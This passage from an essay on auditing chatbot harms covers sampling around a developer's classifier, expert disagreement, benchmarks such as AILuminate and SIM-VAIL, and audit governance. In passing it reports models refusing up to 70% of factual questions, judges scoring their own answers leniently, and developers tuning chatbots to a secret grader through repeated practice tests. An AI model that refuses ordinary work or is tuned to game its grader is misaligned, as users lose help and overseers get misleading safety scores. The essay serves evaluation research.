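5. Run a second instrument, preferably one built by someone else, and read the cases on which the two disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend using at least two benchmarks for claims about illegal activity, malware or financial advice. For privacy, political campaigning and hate, benchmarks disagree so much that the auditor will probably need people to review the answers too.

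6. Report the conclusion at several thresholds. If one chatbot is worse than another at every reasonable cut-off, the choice of cut-off hardly matters. If the order reverses between 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale, readers need to know that.

7. Publish who supplied each part, and what the company refused to provide.

The last step is easy to follow with VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports its validation. Spring Health, a mental health company, built the test and employed the clinicians who checked it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simulated the users and acted as judges, while the tested chatbots came from OpenAI and Google. GPT-4o was both a tested chatbot and a judge. A reader who knows about these connections can decide which parts to check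 again, though they don't make the results wrong, and the ratings were stable across judges.

### Finding one case in a thousand

When a harm is rare, an auditor has to label a very large sample. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful conversations. Finding none would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, three times the true rate. To find the 60 cases needed to measure recall, people would have to read about 60,000 conversations.

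The auditor can avoid most of this work by using the developer's classifier to decide what to read. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 1,599, of which 600 are harmful. It misses the other 400 harmful conversations, but 300 of them score just below the threshold. The auditor can afford 11,000 labels and divides them among three groups.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful cases found, on average | Each labelled case stands for |
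|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,599 | 600 | 1,000 | 375 | 1.6 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 60 | 5 |
| Everything else | 978,401 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 163 |

This sample contains about 435 harmful conversations, while a simple random sample of the same size would contain about 11. To estimate the total, the auditor weights each harmful conversation by the number of conversations it represents. The 375 flagged ones represent about 600 harmful conversations, and the 60 near the threshold represent about 300.

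An auditor who read only flagged conversations would learn the classifier's precision but not that it had missed 400 harmful conversations. Reading those just below the threshold would reveal most of the missed cases. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the largest group, the conversations the tool considered safest. If reviewers read 6,000 of these and find nothing harmful, the group could still contain up to about 490 harmful ones. The auditor would therefore report roughly 900 harmful conversations, plus as many as 490 that the sample couldn't detect.

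Sampling by score gives every conversation a known chance of selection, so auditors can project the results to the conversations they didn't sample. PCAOB's *AS 1105* allows auditors to pick out particular items by hand because they look risky, but not to project those results to everything else.

Pinterest uses a more refined version of this method every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company samples posts according to their number of views multiplied by a risk score, and adds a small constant to each score so that every post has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, this approach found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone.

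Pinterest uses the risk score to help choose which posts to examine, but never as a label. In a simulation, making the score much worse widened the margin of error by 63% but changed the average estimate by less than 0.3%. An outside auditor can therefore use a company's classifier to choose conversations without trusting its labels. But the auditor shouldn't give the score too much weight. When Dobi and colleagues gave it far more influence, the margin of error nearly tripled, because a few low-scoring posts had to represent many others.

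This method can still fail in practice if the classifier gives one kind of harm very low scores. The estimate is then right on average only because a rare discovery counts for so much. In the example above, finding one harmful conversation in the largest group would add 163 to the estimated total, but there is a 54% chance of finding none. The auditor should therefore use a good part of the budget to review low-scoring conversations, and can also search them with a different tool.

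Pinterest uses language models to label its samples, and people check some of the labels. Dobi and colleagues warn that the models may make more mistakes on some posts, such as high-risk ones, so the checkers need a sample drawn the same way as the main one. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can copy the method but can't see the results.

Unflagged material needs checking even when people did the original labelling. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a second review of 500 comments labelled by expert raters, 100 for each of four kinds of violation and 100 that the raters had passed as harmless. At most 2% of the comments labelled as violations seemed to be mistakes, but 8% of the supposedly harmless ones may have broken a rule. If raters had flagged 1,000 of 10,000 comments, those rates would mean at most 20 false alarms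 and 720 missed violations, and an auditor who checked only the flagged comments would find none of the missed violations. The 8% is a rough figure because it comes from only 100 comments.

### When the experts disagree

All these calculations assume that people can tell which conversations are harmful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

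More psychiatrists wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an average of the three psychiatrists' scores would reflect a standard that none of them held. Some consistently gave higher scores than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described three approaches: putting safety first, putting the person's continued engagement first, and giving more weight to culture.

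The clinicians who checked VERA-MH agreed with each other much more, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81. The two studies used different statistics, but the gap between their results is large enough to need an explanation.

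The specific questions probably explain much of the agreement among the VERA-MH clinicians. They filled in a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and fixed rules turned their answers into ratings. They also practised together and received feedback. But they all worked for the company that built the test, and although their agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, the rubric could still be wrong. For example, a psychiatrist might reasonably think that asking directly about suicidal thoughts is a mistake in some conversations.

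An auditor can get more reliable labels by asking narrower questions, as long as it narrows its claims to match. "The chatbot didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in 30% of these conversations" is easier to defend than "30% of its responses were unsafe". If a broad judgement is unavoidable, the auditor can report each expert's rate separately, such as 4%, 7% and 11%, instead of only the 7.3% average, so that readers can see how much the experts disagree.

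### Distressing material, privacy and missing data

Sampling by score makes the reviewers' work more distressing because it exposes them to more harmful conversations, about 435 instead of 11 in the example above. Bentley and colleagues avoided some of this distress by using simulated conversations, and their raters had access to mental health support. At Pinterest, language models do most of the labelling, and trained staff check a smaller number of posts. An auditor has to budget for support and slower work, because tired or upset reviewers will probably make more mistakes.

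Privacy is a harder problem, and it kept Phang and colleagues from checking their classifiers by hand. Asking users for consent helps, as does removing identifying details, which a support group did for some of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied. But people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or in a "clean room", a closed environment where they can analyse sensitive data but not take it away. They also mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have trialled secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the auditor's tests, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

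If only the developer has the data, the auditor should at least control the sample. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to test whether a company's information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. An AI auditor could talk to the developer's chatbot through ordinary accounts, including some conversations that should trigger the classifier, and later check whether those conversations appear in the developer's records. If the developer had left out a random 10% of conversations, 20 planted conversations would have an 88% chance of revealing the omission. This wouldn't work if the developer could recognise the auditor's accounts.

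### Claims that survive without full validation

An auditor that can't get labels, data or the company's cooperation has no good basis for saying that a harm affects 0.1% of conversations, or that a model is safe because a classifier flagged nothing. It can still make some more modest claims.

An auditor can use a single fixed version of the developer's classifier to make a comparison. If the classifier does better than chance and its error rates are the same on both sides, the observed difference will on average point in the right direction but be smaller than the true one. This follows from the formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues.

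An auditor may not be able to check that a classifier's error rates are the same for two chatbots, but can work out how much they would have to differ to explain a gap in the results. If the classifier flags 0.16% of one chatbot's conversations and 0.13% of the other's, a difference of about 0.03 percentage points in specificity would be enough. If it flags flattery in 70% of one chatbot's messages and 40% of the other's, the error rates would have to differ by about 30 points on average. Large differences in common behaviour are therefore much safer to report, unless a developer has trained one of the models against the classifier.

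An auditor can also have people review the cases a tool flags and report the number they confirm as a minimum. In the chats that Moore and colleagues studied, reviewers confirmed 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts. Readers who accept the reviewers' judgement can treat 69 as a minimum, even if the AI judge missed others. A lenient classifier lowers the minimum but doesn't make it false. Comparing two models by their minimums isn't fair, though, because a higher minimum may only mean that the tool works better on that model.

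Findings that go against the interest of the tool's owner, such as Adler's, are also fairly credible, and more so when people have confirmed the flags. If independent readers had confirmed "unwavering agreement" in, say, 70% of the ChatGPT messages in his sample, Adler could have reported a rate of at least 70%, and OpenAI would have had to dispute the readers' judgments rather than the classifier's output.

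## What would independent instruments require, and which exist?

An auditor can spend months checking a developer's classifier and then find that the developer has changed it or shut it down. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore build and govern their own tools. They set out ten requirements, based on what went wrong with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

| Type | Requirement | What it asks for |
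|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind every result, and a fixed version that others can cite |
| Technical | Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Technical | Contextuality | Scores that take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Technical | Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, rather than how confident the model is |
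| Technical | Multilinguality | Separate validation and results for every language |
| Governance | Independence | An open-source tool that no vendor controls, separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Governance | Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling rules that outsiders can audit |
| Governance | Legitimacy | Definitions written with the affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
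| Governance | Accountability | Continuous audits by people other than the maintainers, with published findings and fixes |
| Governance | Sustainability | Funding that no single funder can end by leaving |

Hartmann and colleagues think seven of the ten requirements apply to any measuring tool. They consider contextuality specific to abusive language, but it seems just as important for chatbots. For example, telling an anxious user once that the door is locked is harmless, but doing it forty times a night may feed a compulsion. The uncertainty and legitimacy requirements are based on the assumption that people disagree about what the tool measures, as they do about emotional reliance.

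Under the uncertainty requirement, a score would reflect the share of people who consider a comment toxic. If six out of ten people consider one comment toxic and all ten consider another toxic, an ordinary classifier might score both 0.9. A tool that met the requirement would score them 0.6 and 1.0, so an assessor could see that the first result depends on whose opinion counts.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available toxicity classifier meets both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, runs without Google's servers, but it was trained on data from three competitions held by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. An assessor can download Detoxify and keep the same version indefinitely, but its scores will still reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that profanity is scored as toxic regardless of the author's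 tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has fixed categories, and the model behind it can change.

Assessors can write their own definitions for guard models such as Llama Guard, but Hartmann and colleagues object that people track prompt versions no more carefully than model versions. This objection is more about users' habits than the tools, since anyone can save the model and the exact prompt.

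Some organisations already meet some of these requirements. Contributors to EleutherAI's open-source testing framework, lm-evaluation-harness, raise a test's version number whenever they make a breaking change, and record what they changed. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it. Anthropic later handed over Petri in a similar way.

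### An industry-wide benchmark

Hartmann and colleagues also see MLCommons as a model for independence, accountability and sustainable funding. Its main safety test, AILuminate, prompts a chatbot in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy, and suicide and self-harm, and counts the answers that break the test's rules. MLCommons has about 24,000 prompts per language and publishes half of them for practice.

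Developers have a large part in running MLCommons, which is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations. Its board includes large companies, small companies and academics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that anyone could join. Its listed contributors include employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm, many academics, and one person from the European Commission's AI Office. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. With so many parties involved, one company would find it hard to remove a category that embarrassed it, but a category that embarrassed all the companies might never be included.

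MLCommons at first relied on Llama Guard alone, but it now combines several graders to reduce the effect of any one model's bias towards its own developer's products. It considered guard models from Meta, Google and NVIDIA, among others, and general-purpose models from Meta and Mistral, but it keeps its final choice secret. Developers who had the grader could use it to filter their chatbots' answers and get perfect scores without making the chatbots perfectly safe. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy conflicts with the transparency requirement and prevents outsiders from checking whether the grader shares blind spots with the chatbots it grades.

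Developers can still learn something about the grader, because MLCommons uses the same one in its online practice test and its official test. A developer could run the practice test repeatedly, keep whatever changes improved its score, and so train its model to suit the grader without knowing how the grader works internally.

AILuminate's grades depend on a comparison with small open models. Ghosh and colleagues take the two that do best on the test and use the worse of their scores as the reference. A chatbot that breaks the rules at least three times as often as the reference gets "Poor", and one that breaks them no more than half as often gets "Very Good". For "Excellent", at most 0.1% of answers may break the rules, and no system had achieved this when they wrote. As small open models improve, the reference will too, so a "Good" in 2028 may require much safer answers than a "Good" in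 2025.

Grader errors are the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues have observed. They designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless answers. They argue that comparing the tested model with reference models largely compensates for this, because the grader makes the same mistakes on both. But false alarms also make real differences look smaller. If the grader catches every violation and also flags 2% of harmless answers, a model that produces twice as many violations as a reference model will be flagged less than twice as often.

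| | True violation rate | Measured rate | True grade | Measured grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 2.98% | Good | Good |
| Unsafe chatbot | 4% | 5.92% | Poor | Fair |
| Perfectly safe chatbot | 0% | 2% | Excellent | Good |

The unsafe chatbot has four times as many violations as the reference, but its measured rate is only about twice as high.

MLCommons (2026) has announced a programme to turn the results into a simple risk label for buyers, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems that the label could cover. The programme is also meant to offer developers practice tests for tuning their models, so the same organisation would help companies prepare for the test and then grade them.

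### Simulated patients

AILuminate grades the answer to a single message, so it would miss a chatbot that goes wrong gradually, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested longer conversations using a framework called SIM-VAIL.

Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles. Each combines one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users in conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. Running each profile three times with each chatbot produced 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions related to mental health, and Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual exchanges.

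The chatbots behaved worst with users who had signs of psychosis or mania, and best with those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their behaviour generally got worse as conversations went on. In about 500 conversations, the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbots' replies stayed safer for at least the next five exchanges, though only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

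Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and xAI's Grok 4 the worst. This ranking calls for some caution because Anthropic's models played the users and scored the conversations, which ran on Petri. The team therefore audited Sonnet 4.5 again with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge. Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still better than the 3.02 of the next-best model, GPT-5.

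Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the audit only for Sonnet 4.5, so they cannot rule out, as they claim to, that it came first because related models had audited it. The 3.02 came from the original audit, and the other chatbots' scores might also have changed if GPT-5 had run their audits. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also scored all 810 conversations, which provides better evidence. Its scores correlated with those of Opus 4.5 at 0.91, and the team found no general leniency by either judge towards its own company's models. In a stricter test, though, four other judges were more lenient towards their own answers than the rest were.

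To check the automated scores, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. Their ratings correlated slightly better with the automated judge's (0.49) than with one another's (0.41), but neither correlation is high. Most of the doctors didn't give a specialty, and those who did were mostly general practitioners, so it isn't clear that any were psychiatrists.

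The doctors also saw only one message and one reply at a time, while the study's main finding is about harm that builds up over a conversation. For whole conversations, the team compared the judge's scores with ratings by the lead author, a psychiatrist who had helped design the framework. The scores and ratings agreed well (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the judge applied the rubric much as one of its designers would, but an outside psychiatrist might have disagreed with both.

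The University of Oxford team cautions that the results don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. The team has released the conversations, so anyone who distrusts Claude's scores can have another model or a panel of psychiatrists rescore them.

Microsoft AI also partly funded SIM-VAIL. It paid for the doctors' ratings, while a grant from the UK AI Security Institute paid for the simulations. The senior author works for Microsoft and owns its stock, and the lead author is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI. The study discloses these financial ties. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

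The MIT Media Lab, which worked with OpenAI on the study behind the ChatGPT classifiers, leads a broader project of its own. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on 809 measures of how a chatbot affects people, with about six simulated conversations per measure for each model. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, a majority of the experts agreed with the AI judge. The ranking changed with the users' ages and the weight given to each measure, so the makers of an independent benchmark can also affect which models rank highest.

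### Governments and rival developers

Government institutes don't sell chatbots, and developers sometimes give them early access to models. The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own scenarios and scoring instructions for its sabotage tests, which gave it more control than most academics have. But outsiders can't always use a government's results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the institute had published results for five models without naming them.

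Governments also have their own priorities. In June 2025, the US commerce secretary told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British institute's American counterpart, to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Its parent agency, NIST, says its international work aims to "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". This mandate fits tests for hacking much better than tests for emotional dependence.

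The British and American institutes belong to an international network, NAAIMES (2026), which published shared guidance in July 2026. The guidance mostly covers tests of what models can do, and is written for people running existing tests rather than designing new ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network this year, says there is still no settled practice for testing whole AI systems as opposed to models. This matters for chatbots because the product people use has instructions, memory and safety filters that the underlying model may lack. SIM-VAIL also tested models rather than finished products, since its users talked to the models through APIs.

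Developers can also test one another's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

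A rival developer has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them. It may have a reason to exaggerate them, although two companies that test each other might both prefer to be lenient. Either way, a developer still chooses the tests, so they will miss any harm that neither company measures. Anthropic has since used Petri to test competitors' models without needing their agreement, but with only the access any customer has.

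### Which parts are independent?

None of these instruments is independent of developers in every respect.

| Instrument | Who defines the harm | Who scores it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its training data | An open model that anyone can run | Computing |
| AILuminate | A working group that includes developers' staff | A secret combination of models | Prompts from three suppliers, human labelling, long-term maintenance |
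| SIM-VAIL | Three psychiatrists, one employed by Microsoft | Anthropic's models | 810 conversations, 31 paid rating sessions |
| ImpactBench | Experts and the makers of 26 benchmarks | A language model, with some expert review | 48,540 conversations, experts' time |
| UK institute's sabotage tests | The institute | Language models, with human review | Specialist staff, realistic test environments |
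| Anthropic and OpenAI's exchange | The rival developer | The rival developer | Staff time at both companies |

Assessors keep using developers' models as judges largely because human judges cost much more. RAND found that its best automated grader did about as well as a small group of non-experts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. However, its graders' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points, too large for many comparisons between chatbots.

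A team that can't afford an independent judge can often still afford to measure how much its current judge disagrees with clinicians. SIM-VAIL's doctors received $65 per session, or about $2,000 in fees for their 31 sessions. Measuring the error rate for a rare harm would cost far more.

Control over harm definitions probably matters more than control over the judge, because a biased judge is easy to replace. If Jigsaw's labels leave out a kind of abuse, every classifier trained on them may miss it, and running several won't help.

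### Letting the auditor choose

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating those the company has selected. In EU audits of large platforms, by contrast, the company supplies the benchmark. Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which should prevent a company from citing an old audit after changing its model.

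An auditor's freedom to choose a metric does little good if the company can hire a more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contract terms that prevent this, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. People moving between developers and auditors would also have to observe a cooling-off period. A separate body, modelled on the PCAOB, would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

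Cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. A strict rule might have kept Petri's lead author from working on the UK institute's sabotage tests, and those tests would probably have been worse without him. A reasonable compromise might be to let experts like him give technical advice but not decide what counts as a failure.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Auditors now achieve the first level at best. The second, which the group sets as a near-term goal for the leading developers, would rely less on companies' own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. So even if companies accepted all these proposals now, an audit would still depend partly on their honesty.

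### Money and data

Perspective was free for its users because Google paid for it, and nobody had built a replacement when Google stopped. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost of a successor. If five funders each paid a fifth, losing one would slow maintenance rather than close the tool. Hartmann and colleagues admit that no durable model for shared funding exists. Research grants usually end long before a tool does, and someone has to revalidate a toxicity classifier every time language changes. They call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, but they don't estimate its cost.

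AI developers could fund independent instruments without controlling how the money is spent. The PCAOB gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, which can't withhold payment if they dislike a finding. AI developers could pay a similar levy, in proportion to their revenue, to a body that chose which instruments to support. Government grants could also help, but a new government can cut them, so a mix of levies and grants seems safest.

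Even a well-funded instrument can't measure how common a harm is without data from real use, and that data can change which chatbot looks worse. Suppose chatbot A responds dangerously in 10% of conversations with manic users, and chatbot B in 5%. If one in 10,000 of A's conversations is with a manic user, and one in 1,000 of B's, then A responds dangerously to manic users in 10 conversations per million, and B in 50.

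An independent team would need a random sample of each developer's real conversations. Like auditors, it could analyse the sample in a clean room. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

### The case against separate instruments

The most practical objection to independent instruments is that they duplicate work and make results harder to compare. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the most advanced models by March 2024. Even the same benchmark can give different results in different software. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on supposedly identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

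This is a good argument for shared records and common test material, but not for a single instrument. If every new instrument scored the same set of human-labelled conversations, readers could compare their results. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores could serve this purpose for toxicity. If all auditors relied on one instrument, their results would look more consistent, but nobody could tell whether they shared the same errors.

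Developers may also help write the common standard. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to develop shared criteria for testing AI systems, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members. Shared criteria could make results much easier to compare. But if these criteria became the norm, auditors would again be using definitions that the companies they assess had helped to write.

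Independent assessors' weaker expertise matters more for some harms than for others. Academic hate-speech models did worse than Perspective in realistic conditions, so an independent toxicity classifier could well be less accurate at first. In mental health, the experts are mostly clinicians, whom developers also have to hire. SIM-VAIL used a small team, free software and commercially available models to test for problems that a much larger industry benchmark can't detect. Where developers have better technology, assessors can use their own definition with a developer's model and have people check the results.

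Security is the strongest reason to limit openness. Auditors with access to a model's weights could leak them, and a published test for biological weapons could help someone build one. Contextual scoring also requires more personal data about the people in a conversation, who may be especially vulnerable. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. These risks can justify keeping model weights, private conversations and some test prompts secret, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold a classifier's error rates or the definition of emotional reliance.
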